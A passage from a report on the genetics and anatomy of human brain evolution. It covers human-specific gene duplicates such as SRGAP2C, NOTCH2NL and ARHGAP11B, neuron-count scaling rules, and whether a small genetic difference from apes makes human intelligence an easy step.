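Only humans have extra copies of *SRGAP2*. *Evolution of human-specific neural SRGAP2 genes by incomplete segmental duplication* (Dennis, Nuttle and colleagues, 2012) dates the first duplication to about 3.4 million years ago. It copied the first nine exons of the original gene, now called *SRGAP2A*, and its promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene. Two larger duplications later copied this partial gene, now called *SRGAP2B*, producing *SRGAP2C* about 2.4 million years ago and *SRGAP2D* about one million years ago.

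The complete gene has 22 exons. According to *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*, the truncated protein consists of little more than the F-BAR domain, which lacks its last 49 amino acids and ends in seven new ones. Fossati et al. (2016), in *SRGAP2 and Its Human-Specific Paralog*, report that SRGAP2C binds to SRGAP2A through this domain and inhibits it. The truncated protein is unstable, and the cell destroys SRGAP2A along with it.

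In *Inhibition of SRGAP2 Function by Its Human-Specific Paralogs Induces Neoteny* (2012), Charrier, Joshi and colleagues put the human gene into mouse neurons. The effect was much like losing the mouse's own *SRGAP2*. Spines matured more slowly, and the neurons ended up with more and longer spines, as human neurons do. Biologists call this prolonging of youthful features neoteny. According to the review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, most later work has focused on *SRGAP2C* because it is more active in the human brain than *SRGAP2B* and delays maturation more strongly. The review finds no direct evidence that either gene is involved in abnormally small brains.

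Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, traced where the additional synapses come from. They bred mice with the human gene at a chosen place in the genome, avoiding the random placement that was a problem with the first HARE5 mice. In some mice they switched the gene on in only a few neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then infected those neurons with a modified rabies virus, which crosses from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals and stops there. The number of neurons the virus reached, divided by the number it started from, is a measure of how many inputs each neuron has.

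In a comparison of seven mice with the gene and ten without it, neurons with the gene received more inputs from other areas of the cortex, including an area that controls movement and the matching whisker area on the other side of the brain. Inputs from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, didn't change. Within the whisker area, the neurons received more excitatory inputs but no more inhibitory ones.

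The added connections changed how the cortex handled touch. Schmidt and colleagues vibrated a bar against the whiskers of mice that had the gene in all their excitatory cortical neurons. About 34 per cent of the neurons they recorded became more active, compared with 23 per cent in ordinary mice. Activity between touches was lower, so the response to touch stood out more clearly. A computer model of the circuit reproduced some of the main changes when the researchers strengthened one set of its connections.

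The team also tested whether mice could learn to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers and lick left or right for a reward. A mouse counted as a learner if it reached 75 per cent correct within 50 daily sessions. In the first group, 62.5 per cent of ordinary mice and 88.9 per cent of mice with *SRGAP2C* learned the task. In the second group, the figures were 58.3 and 90.9 per cent.

This is the best evidence that a human-specific gene can improve learning in an animal, but it is weak. The experiment compared 20 ordinary mice with 18 altered ones, and the difference in the number of learners was only just significant (p = 0.043). By my calculation, one more failure among the altered mice would have raised the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Similar results in two groups are more reassuring than a result from one. It is also unclear what improved. The altered mice took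 fewer sessions to master an earlier stage of training, which they could pass by alternating left and right without feeling the surfaces. They may therefore have been better at learning rules as well as at touch.

### SRGAP2C in monkeys

A mouse brain is much smaller than a primate's and lacks many of its features, so Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, added *SRGAP2C* to cynomolgus macaques. They injected fertilised eggs with a virus carrying the gene and transferred the embryos to 42 surrogate mothers, 11 of which became pregnant. With a second round of breeding, the project produced 15 transgenic monkeys, including fetuses, and four of them reached adulthood.

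The researchers repeatedly scanned four altered monkeys and four ordinary ones from three months to three years of age. At three months the altered monkeys had smaller brains. The ordinary monkeys' brains reached full size during the study, while the altered monkeys' brains were still growing at three years. This looks like the slow development that distinguishes human children, but the altered infants also weighed less, so part of the early difference may reflect slower growth of the whole body.

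Two altered monkeys examined at age two had more spines on neurons in the touch area than two ordinary monkeys did, and the extra spines were of an immature type. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which matters more for planning and reasoning, had no more spines than usual.

In one test, the monkeys had to pick food out of small holes. The altered monkeys were slower than the others at three to four years old, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. They also did better at gathering peanuts from a small staircase behind a transparent plate, and they less often made the mistake of reaching straight at the plate, which takes some self-control to avoid.

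These are improvements in skilled movement, with a hint of better self-control, in at most four animals. Meng and colleagues also wanted to test working memory, but the standard task was too difficult for this species. They say that more cognitive tests are needed, and that the gene may have acted differently than it normally would because they drove it with a promoter other than its own.

Neoteny might help intelligence by giving the brain longer to learn from experience. This would fit the cultural view that the genetic change had to make people better learners. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *What makes us human*, a researcher involved in the mouse work describes this as one of several "hypotheses and conjectures" and adds, "in a sense, we have no idea". Researchers have only recently been able to induce neoteny in mice and study its effects.

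### NOTCH2NL and the timing of neuron production

Radial glia can make either more radial glia or neurons. Notch receptors, which are proteins on their surface, help control which they make. When a protein called Delta on a neighbouring cell activates a cell's Notch receptors, the cell keeps dividing and takes longer to become a neuron. *NOTCH2* is the gene for one of these receptors.

*NOTCH2NL* arose from the duplication of about 70,000 letters of DNA, including the first four exons of *NOTCH2*. Formerly non-coding DNA became its fifth and last exon. Humans have three working copies, *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* and *NOTCH2NLC*, whose proteins differ by only a few amino acids. A fourth copy, *NOTCH2NLR*, is probably a pseudogene.

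Two teams, led by Ian Fiddes and Ikuo Suzuki, published the main experiments on *NOTCH2NL* in 2018. Adding the gene to developing cortical cells delayed their conversion into neurons, and removing it from human organoids made neurons appear sooner. Suzuki's team followed individual human progenitors and found that those with added *NOTCH2NL* produced more descendant cells and eventually more neurons.

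Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, describe the copies as interfering with Notch signalling. The 2018 experiments suggest how this interference strengthens the signal overall. Delta can also block the receptors of the cell that makes it, and NOTCH2NL seems to relieve this block.

A delay can raise the final number of neurons because, as in Sapolsky's account, an extra round of division doubles the number of cells that later produce them. The gain depends on those cells having enough time left to produce neurons.

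Genetic variation among people provides a rough check on these laboratory results. The copies lie in region 1q21.1 of chromosome 1, where long, nearly identical stretches of DNA can misalign when sperm or eggs form. As a result, some people lack a large segment of the region and others have an extra copy of it. Deletions are associated with small heads and schizophrenia, and duplications with large heads and autism. Fiddes's team found that the breakpoints lie in the *NOTCH2NL* genes, so the number of *NOTCH2NL* copies changes too. The direction of the association with head size fits the experiments, but the segment contains other genes that could affect brain size.

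### What other apes and other people have

Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas also have partial copies of *NOTCH2*. Real and colleagues found 26 in the genomes of non-human apes, most of which seem to have arisen independently of the human ones. None appears to make a stable protein. None has the four-letter deletion in the last exon that changes the final 19 or 20 amino acids of the human proteins. Experiments had already shown that the human proteins need this deletion.

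Several ape lineages had the duplication, but only in ours did a copy acquire the small change that made it useful. The date of that change is uncertain. Real and colleagues estimate that the human copies originated about 4.9 million years ago and that the protein-making ones began to diverge about three million years ago (range 2.2 to 3.7 million), shortly before our ancestors' brains began to grow substantially.

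Egyes and Gokhman warn that gene conversion could make the estimates too young. In gene conversion, a repair process copies letters from one stretch of DNA over a similar one. This makes two old copies look alike, so the method may date the last conversion instead of the duplication. Gene conversion could also make copies that humans share with other apes look as if they had arisen separately.

The region was hard to study in detail because standard sequencing breaks DNA into short fragments that could come from any of the gene copies. Real and colleagues used long fragments to examine 69 copies of the human genome from 14 population groups, plus a reference genome. They found 11 arrangements of the *NOTCH2NL* genes, the most common of which occurred in 42 per cent of the genomes.

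*NOTCH2NLA* was present in every genome. *NOTCH2NLC* was missing from four. Gene conversion had turned *NOTCH2NLB* into another *NOTCH2NLA* in 23 of the 69, so people can evidently do without *B* if they have more of *A*. This supports a suggestion that Fiddes's team had made, that the combined amount of the two matters more than having both. (The paper's summary says that 28 per cent of the genomes have large rearrangements of this general kind. The results describe conversions in about 28 of the 69 genomes, which is 41 per cent, so a count may have slipped in as a percentage.)

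In a tenth of the genomes, gene conversion had overwritten most of the pseudogene *NOTCH2NLR* with sequence from *NOTCH2*. Real and colleagues suspected that this had made the pseudogene functional again. They put the converted version, the ordinary pseudogene and *NOTCH2NLB* into a standard human cell line. All three produced RNA, but only *NOTCH2NLB* produced a stable protein. The converted version still lacked the four-letter deletion.

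The team then grew brain organoids from one person's cells to see how the copies are controlled. *NOTCH2NLA* and *NOTCH2NLB* produced about three times as much RNA as the others. Nearly 87 per cent of the accessible stretches of DNA around the genes, where regulatory proteins can attach, also occur near another copy, while about 12 per cent were specific to one copy. The duplications evidently copied regulatory DNA along with the gene, although it is more accessible around some copies than others. Measuring accessibility can't determine whether a stretch raises or lowers a gene's activity, or which gene it controls.

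### ARHGAP11B and a single altered letter

*ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of *ARHGAP11A* that arose around five million years ago. The copy probably behaved much like its parent until a single C became a G. This created a new splice site, and cells began to cut 55 extra letters out of the gene's RNA. Because 55 isn't a multiple of three, the cut shifted how the rest of the RNA is read, replacing the end of the protein with 47 amino acids found in no other protein. The mutation also changed the protein's function, so that it now acts in the mitochondria and alters how progenitor cells use fuel, rather than opposing its parent.

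*ARHGAP11B* affects basal progenitors, dividing cells that lie further from the inner surface of the developing brain than ordinary radial glia. Large, folded cortices have many of them. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* lists both *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* as genes that make cortical progenitors renew themselves.

Marta Florio and colleagues reported in 2015 that *ARHGAP11B* increased the number of basal progenitors in mouse embryos, and that the normally smooth cortex began to fold in some of them. In ferrets, which already have a folded cortex and more basal progenitors than mice, the gene increased the number of these cells further and lengthened the period in which they produced neurons. Michael Heide and colleagues found in 2020 that it made the cortex larger and more folded in marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth brain. They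 used the gene's own human promoter, which avoids one of the doubts about the *SRGAP2C* monkeys. But they ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so they could not study behaviour.

Organoids come closest to the situation of our ancestors. Adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids increased the number of basal progenitors, and disabling it in human organoids reduced their number to about the chimpanzee level. The gene can therefore produce this difference and is necessary for it, at least in tissue that resembles a very early fetal brain. Organoids stop developing normally long before a cortex reaches its final size.

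### Hundreds of untested candidates

Real and colleagues also name *TBC1D3* and *CROCCP2*, which increase the number of progenitors. *The birth of a human-specific neural gene by incomplete duplication* (Dougherty, Nuttle and colleagues, 2017) describes *HYDIN2*, which arose when a duplication of 364,000 letters copied 79 exons from the middle of a much larger gene.

The geneticist James Sikela told Nature (2012) that his team had identified dozens of duplicated genes unique to humans, many of them active in the brain. More complete genomes have raised the number. Daniela Soto and colleagues searched the first complete human genome and in 2025 reported more than 300 copies that occurred in everyone they examined and are active in the developing brain. They tested nine genes in zebrafish larvae, and two stood out: *GPR89B* enlarged the brain and *FRMPD2B* altered signals at synapses. Zebrafish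 have no cortex, so even these two need further tests, and hundreds of other candidates remain untested.

Smaller changes to genes that affect dendritic spines are equally unexplored. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists six such genes with human-specific variants whose effects are still unknown. The few well-studied genes may not be the most important, since researchers chose them partly because the parent gene's function was already known.

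### What a copy costs in bits

A duplication, like the repeated page in the novel, takes few bits to describe. For *NOTCH2NL*, the description needs four items:

- where the original starts, among 3.1 billion letters: 31.5 bits
- how long it is, about 70,000 letters: 16.1 bits
- where the copy goes: 31.5 bits
- which way round it goes: 1 bit

This comes to about 80 bits, whereas spelling out the 70,000 letters at two bits each would take 140,000. Doubling the length of the stretch adds only one bit, so *HYDIN2*, which is more than five times as long as *NOTCH2NL*, takes about 83 bits.

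Specifying a single substitution takes about 33 bits, rounded up to 34 in the earlier calculations. A duplication takes about as many bits as two and a half substitutions. *ARHGAP11B*, which arose through a duplication and one decisive substitution, takes roughly 115 bits.

The copies have changed since the events these figures describe. *NOTCH2NLA* and the region around it now match the original at about 99.3 per cent of positions. At that rate, 70,000 letters contain about 490 differences, and listing them by the method used for the whole genome takes about 5,000 bits. Most of the 490 are probably neutral. The four-letter deletion isn't, and describing it to someone who already has the copy takes only about 20 bits.

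The pseudogene *NOTCH2NLR* took as many bits to create as *NOTCH2NLB*, but it makes no stable protein. The chimpanzee copies took about as many bits and apparently do nothing for the brain. Twenty more bits distinguish a useless copy from one that may have helped to enlarge the cortex. As with changes to switches, the number of bits does not predict the size of the effect. Eighty bits are enough only because the ape genome already contained *NOTCH2*.

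Duplicated genes therefore add almost nothing to the upper limit on the genetic difference. If 300 copies mattered to the brain, at 80 bits each, they would take 24,000 bits, or three kilobytes. If each copy also had one decisive substitution, the total would be 34,000 bits. This is close to the forum estimate of 25,000 bits for human accelerated regions and under one per cent of the smallest estimate for substitutions that affect the brain.

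Selection had to supply only about 14 of the 80 bits, which is the information Kimura's measure assigns to taking a new copy from one chromosome in 20,000 to the whole population. Mutation supplied the rest by chance, and there is no evidence that the copy needed those exact positions. One that started a few hundred letters earlier, or landed somewhere else on the chromosome, might have worked just as well.

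### Whether one gene has made an animal much cleverer

No reported experiment has come close to giving an animal an ability new to its species, such as combining symbols by a rule or copying a procedure of many steps. In the best results, the share of mice that learned to tell two textures apart rose by 30 percentage points, and a handful of macaques got better at reaching for food. Adult mice with *ARHGAP11B* have a larger cortex, and in one study they adapted more readily when a familiar task changed.

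This is evidence against the idea that any one of these genes alone makes a mammal's brain humanlike. It is weaker evidence about our ancestors because, as with HARE5, the same change may have had a larger effect in a cortex already large and slow to grow. A human gene also has to work with a mouse's proteins, often in the wrong amounts. And the tests are simple, partly because the animals fail harder ones with or without the gene.

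The dates also suggest that several changes contributed to human intelligence. The duplication behind *ARHGAP11B* is about five million years old and *SRGAP2C* is about 2.4 million years old. The working *NOTCH2NL* copies probably date from about the same time as *SRGAP2C*. All of them predate the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, so Neanderthals must have inherited them too. None can therefore be the sudden, recent change that Berwick and Chomsky's account of Merge requires. If these genes contributed, they did so over millions of years, alongside other changes.

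Outside experts were cautious when the first *SRGAP2* papers appeared. The neuroscientist Genevieve Konopka told Nature that "one has to be cautious" about crediting one gene with brain evolution, though she thought the papers made a good case that *SRGAP2* had influenced human cognition. Sikela expected it to be one of many such genes.

A chimpanzee with all three genes would be the most informative animal to study, but creating one would be ethically indefensible. A macaque with several of the genes at once would be a fairer test than any so far, although it would raise some of the same objections. Until someone runs that test, the strongest evidence about the three genes concerns their effects on the numbers of cells and synapses. Whether more cells and synapses are enough to explain human thought depends on how the fully developed human brain compares with an ape's.

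## Whether the human brain is an enlarged ape brain

Enlarging an ape brain would take few new genetic instructions, perhaps only those for Sapolsky's extra rounds of cell division. Features that don't follow from growth, such as a new connection between two areas, would each need their own instructions. Yudkowsky expects most of what matters to be features like these. One way to test this is to predict from other primates' brains what a primate brain of human size would look like, then see where ours differs.

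### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

Textbooks long gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel recounts that she and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where the figure came from, and nobody could name a source. Neurons are hard to count because their density varies so much across the brain that estimates from a few thin slices can be misleading.

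The two researchers had avoided this problem by dissolving the tissue. They grind a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei counts cells. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly mixed, count those in a small measured volume and multiply to get the total. They then use an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron, to find what share of the cells are neurons. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* checked the technique on the main visual area of a chimpanzee. The count from dissolved tissue was 658 million neurons and the count from slices was 695 million, a difference of about five per cent.

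Herculano-Houzel compared these counts with brain weight. Within a group of related species, weight rises as N^*b*, where N is the number of neurons. In rodents *b* is about 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much, because the neurons get larger. In primates *b* is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only 11 times as much. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) first reported the primate rule.

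Primates seem to have evolved this dense packing of neurons long before humans existed. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that hoofed mammals follow the same cortical scaling rule as rodents and several other groups, which suggests that primates departed from an older mammalian pattern. If so, the instructions for dense packing would already be in the chimpanzee genome and need not be among the genetic changes specific to humans.

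The rule relating brain mass to neuron number, fitted only to nonhuman primates, gives 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram brain. Herculano-Houzel's group counted an average of 86 billion in the brains of four men.

| Brain | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86 billion | 16 billion | Counted |
| Primate brain of 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion | Primate rule |
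| Rodent brain of 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion | Rodent rule |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | – | Primate rule |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 7.4 billion | Primate rule for the whole brain; cortex counted on one side and doubled |

Several of the neuron figures for apes are predictions. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, counted cells only in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons, in one gorilla and three orangutans. The sizes of the cerebellum and cortex predicted from these counts matched the real sizes. This supports the scaling rules, but the statement that humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees still compares a count for humans with a prediction for chimpanzees.

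Researchers have counted neurons directly in a chimpanzee's cortex. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* sampled 742 places and estimated 3.7 billion neurons. Two such hemispheres would have 7.4 billion, about a quarter of the 28 billion predicted for the whole brain and close to the cortex's expected share under the rule.

Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) adds an explanation for why other apes' brains did not scale up. A brain uses about six kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever the species, so the 58 billion neurons humans have beyond the number predicted for a chimpanzee would need about 350 kilocalories a day. Apes already spend much of the day eating, which limits how much more energy they can get. She suggests that cooking removed this limit by making food faster to eat and richer in energy.

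### How well the rule fits

The rule predicts the total number of neurons in the human brain better than the number in each part. It predicts 25 billion in the cortex and 61 billion in the cerebellum, whereas Herculano-Houzel's group found 16 billion and 69 billion, so the errors nearly cancel. The cortex has 36 per cent fewer neurons than predicted, though Herculano-Houzel calls it "slightly below expectations". Part of the reason is that a human cortex weighs less than the rule predicts, but even for its actual weight, her formula gives about 22 billion neurons.

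A human cortex therefore has a little over twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, although the whole brain weighs nearly four times as much. The neuron ratio is uncertain because estimates for humans vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, with individuals in each study differing by a factor of about two. Those averages are 1.4 to 2.8 times the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion.

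The figure of 86 billion is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that the four men had about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion neurons. With so few brains, the average for all men could lie between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but the rule would still predict about 81 billion for their average weight. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses the difficulty of postmortem research on human brains.

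The uncertainty has only a limited effect on the question of scaling. Even 61 billion, the bottom of Goriely's range for women, is more than twice the number predicted for a chimpanzee and within about a third of what the rule predicts for a 1.5-kilogram brain. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons that a primate brain of its size should have, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that it matches to within seven per cent. The total also doesn't show how the neurons are arranged and connected, as Herculano-Houzel acknowledges.

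### Where the extra cortex is

Many accounts of human intelligence emphasise the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. Korbinian Brodmann's measurements from the early twentieth century, repeated in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, put it at nearly 30 per cent of the cortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Modern estimates of the difference are smaller. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that its share of the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Its share of the white matter, the long fibres that connect distant areas, is 1.7 times as large.

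*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) comes to the opposite conclusion by counting cells. The prefrontal region holds about eight per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The two results are partly compatible, because a region can grow in volume without gaining a larger share of the neurons. The studies also define the region differently. The species list in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) contains no great apes, so the counts can't directly settle a question about humans and chimpanzees.

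Comparison with macaques helps to separate the effect of brain size. Donahue and colleagues found that the human prefrontal share of grey matter is up to 1.9 times the macaque's, which makes the chimpanzee's about 1.6 times the macaque's. The share therefore rose more from macaque to chimpanzee than from chimpanzee to human, as one might expect if it increases with brain size. The prefrontal share of white matter doesn't fit this pattern, since it rose by a factor of 1.4 from macaque to chimpanzee and 1.7 from chimpanzee to human.

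Scaling doesn't obviously explain the extra white matter. In Herculano-Houzel's model, the number of cortical neurons that send fibres through the white matter grows only as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons, because connecting every neuron to every other would take too much space. With 2.2 times as many neurons, the share that send long fibres should fall by about 12 per cent. Humans' extra white matter beneath one region suggests a local change, perhaps in how many fibres neurons there grow or how thickly those fibres are insulated.

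In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans that trace fibres to compare the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that links frontal and temporal areas important for language, in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The human bundle reaches far into the lower temporal lobe, where the other species have much weaker connections or none that the scans could detect. This difference is one of the better candidates for a separate genetic instruction, although it might have required only a small adjustment to the guidance signals that already steer fibres in apes.

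*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports few anatomical differences in kind between human brains and those of other primates, and even the classic language areas have counterparts in other species. Semendeferi (2001) found area 10, at the front of the brain, in chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gibbons. Its structure is similar in all of them, but the width of its layers and the space for connections vary between species.

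Smaller structures can depart from scaling too. The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei involved in emotion and social behaviour. Its lateral nucleus has the most neurons in humans, whereas its basal nucleus has the most in apes. *Neuronal populations in the basolateral nuclei of the amygdala are differentially increased* (2012) found 59 per cent more neurons in the human lateral nucleus than expected from the trend in other primates. A general instruction for cells to keep dividing would have enlarged the neighbouring nuclei as well, so the increase probably needed at least one genetic change that acts locally.

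A general instruction can also produce uneven growth, however. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington showed that mammalian brain regions finish producing neurons in much the same order, and that those that finish late grow most as brains get larger. Suppose progenitor cells divide for ten rounds in one region and 20 in another. Lengthening the whole schedule by a tenth adds one round to the first and two to the second, so the first region doubles while the second quadruples. This can explain why the cortex outgrew the brainstem. It explains the prefrontal cortex less well, because in macaques the visual cortex is among the last areas to finish.

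### Cell types and single neurons

A new mental ability might depend on a new kind of neuron. Biologists now look for new kinds by measuring which genes are active in individual cells and grouping cells with similar activity into types. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* explains that older studies, which measured whole pieces of tissue, could mistake a change in the mixture of cells for a change in gene activity within cells.

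In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared single cell nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, an area that helps with language, in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar mixtures of cell types in similar layers. Gene activity in neurons had changed faster on the human branch, but only a few hundred genes had a pattern unique to humans. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* matched 57 cell types across the same five species. By a looser criterion, it found extensive differences between humans and the others in 3,383 of 14,131 genes. Only 139 of these genes also had a pattern of working together with other genes that was stable across other animals but had diverged strongly in humans.

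A few cells differ more sharply. In a 2022 comparison of prefrontal cortex, Shaojie Ma and colleagues found that certain human interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, make an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, while the corresponding chimpanzee cells make a different signalling molecule. Brain size doesn't obviously explain this difference, though one altered enhancer might. Overall, the results are evidence against new types of neuron as the basis of human intelligence. Hundreds of adjustments to existing types remain possible, and either one changed transcription factor or several hundred changed enhancers could have produced them.

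Neurons of the same type can differ in shape between species. Textbooks draw Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, with one main dendrite, a branch that collects incoming signals. *Purkinje cells evolved to have increasingly complex architecture* (Pusdekar, 2026) reports on a preprint that examined more than 1,700 of these cells in mice and 11 primate species. About four per cent of the cells had two or more main dendrites in spider monkeys and marmosets, compared with about 30 per cent in non-human apes and 55 per cent in humans. Each main dendrite may learn separately, so the change could add computing power without adding cells.

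The split dendrites could also be a by-product of growth. The neuroscientist Samuel Wang, who did not take part in the research, told Pusdekar that dendrites may split once they get large enough. The rise from monkeys to apes to humans fits this explanation, since brain size increases in the same order. Christian Hansel, whose laboratory did the work, points to electric fish, which have more cells with split dendrites than zebrafish do and may need them to coordinate their senses and movements.

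Claims about cortical neurons are harder to assess because researchers record from living human neurons in tissue that surgeons remove from patients, often to treat epilepsy or tumours (*Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*), and there is no comparable supply from apes. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues compared large cortical neurons from ten mammals and found that human cells had far fewer open channels for electrical current than the trend across the other species predicted for their size. The ten species included macaques and marmosets but no apes, so the change could have happened before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The same doubt applies to the modelling research in Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026), which describes human neurons as branching more elaborately than those of other mammals but doesn't compare them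 with chimpanzee neurons.

### A longer schedule

Organoids let researchers directly compare the first few months of human and chimpanzee brain development. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* found that the two species' organoids were very similar. Gene activity differed most between progenitors and neurons, and second most between species.

Live imaging did reveal one difference, in the stage of cell division when the chromosomes line up before separating. This stage lasted longer in human progenitors than in chimpanzee ones. There was no such difference in non-neural cells. The delay is only minutes in a cycle of many hours, so it barely affects how many times the cells can divide during development, but it may reduce errors in sharing out chromosomes. In 2022 the same group traced much of the delay to three amino acid changes in two proteins.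 The changes arose after our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals. Restoring the older amino acids in human organoids shortened the stage and increased these errors to about the chimpanzee level. Describing the three substitutions takes about 100 bits.

A delay earlier in development probably matters more for brain size. Silvia Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues reported in 2021 that human brain organoids outgrow those of chimpanzees and gorillas within days. The first progenitors multiply quickly while they are short and broad, and slow down when they become long and thin. This change took about five days in the other apes and about seven in humans. Activating the gene *ZEB2* early made human organoids develop more like those of the other apes. The delay produces more cells by changing the timing of an existing step. The extra *NOTCH2NL* copies also do this, by delaying the production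 of neurons.

Human brain development also seems to take longer after birth. In 2012 Xiling Liu and colleagues measured gene activity in the prefrontal cortex at different ages. Genes involved in synapses were most active at about five years in humans, but before the first birthday in chimpanzees and macaques. The cerebellum showed no such shift. But in 2013 Serena Bianchi and colleagues counted synapses in chimpanzees and found that their density peaked between three and five years, not far from the human pattern. They concluded that much of the slowing came before the two lineages split.

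Both results are uncertain because tissue from young chimpanzees is scarce. If Liu's is right, development of part of the human cortex was delayed separately from the cerebellum, and slowing all brain development uniformly would not be enough to produce the human pattern. If Bianchi's is right, humans inherited more of their long childhood from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, and the changes specific to humans are smaller. *SRGAP2C* slows the maturation of dendritic spines, which shows that one gene can delay synapse development. Even a delay confined to the cortex might therefore not take many genetic instructions.

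### What size alone predicts

If more neurons were enough, we might expect people with larger brains to reason better. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test among more than 13,000 British adults. This is lower than Yudkowsky's 0.3, and means that brain volume accounts for less than four per cent of the variation in scores. Early family studies found no significant link between siblings' brain sizes and their abilities. A larger study of 1,022 people by James Lee and colleagues in 2019 found a correlation of 0.18 within families, so differences in upbringing between families don't explain the whole effect.

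The weak correlation is compatible with the scaling view, because people with larger brains may not have more neurons. Among the five women's brains in Goriely's data, the lightest (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. Herculano-Houzel warns that the rule for comparing species doesn't apply to individuals, and her group's preliminary data on rats of the same age showed no relation between brain size and neuron number.

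The correlation of 0.18 between brain size and IQ suggests that volume alone might matter little. If the relationship is causal, an increase of one standard deviation in brain size adds about 2.7 IQ points. Shrinking the brain to a quarter of its size would be a decrease of about 14 standard deviations on the scale used earlier for brain growth, and would lower IQ by just under 40 points. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be trusted, but it implies that the person would have an intellectual disability, not the mind of a chimpanzee.

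Neanderthals count against the scaling view only if their minds were much less capable than ours, and archaeologists disagree about whether they were. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas estimated from skull sizes that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion neurons, and that Neanderthals and their close relative *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion, the same as living people. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that Neanderthals and modern humans evolved their large brains separately. The two brains may also differ in their proportions. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* cites evidence that the cerebellum is relatively large in living humans and apes but not in our recent extinct relatives.

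People with very small brains are harder to reconcile with the idea that the human brain is an enlarged ape brain. In primary microcephaly, mutations in genes that neural progenitors need to divide leave adults with brains of around 430 grams, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee. Most people with the condition have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, and few learn to read, but many speak and manage everyday tasks. No chimpanzee has learned to speak in sentences, even when raised in a human home.

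Brain size therefore can't be the only thing that separates humans from chimpanzees. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody has established how many neurons a microcephalic brain contains, and the mutations may harm the brain in ways other than shrinking it. But a person with microcephaly has the rest of the human genome, including the changes that affect connections, gene activity and the pace of childhood. Some of those changes must allow a brain of nearly ape size to acquire language, and extra rounds of cell division alone would not supply them.

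## Whether a small genetic difference makes the step an easy one

Deutsch inferred from the small number of differences that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". But even if the changes behind human intelligence can be described in somewhere between three kilobytes, the forum estimate, and a few megabytes, the description is useful only to someone who already has an ape to modify, and its length doesn't include the work of finding the changes.

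### What the ape costs

One way to describe a human is to describe an ape and then list the corrections. In the notation used earlier for description length,

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human | ape) + a few bits to join the two parts

Information theorists call this kind of sum a chain rule. Comparing the two genomes limits K(human | ape) but not K(ape). In the example of the novel, a printer who had lost the first edition would need 500,000 bits in addition to the corrections.

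A chimpanzee genome takes about 775 megabytes at two bits per letter. Much of that is repeats, but even the tenth that seems to matter takes 78 megabytes, about 20 times the 3.7 megabytes this report allowed earlier for the human substitutions in that tenth. A critic of Deutsch on an internet forum accepted that general intelligence might need little insight beyond what is needed to build an ape, but objected that "we have no idea about how to build a chimpanzee".

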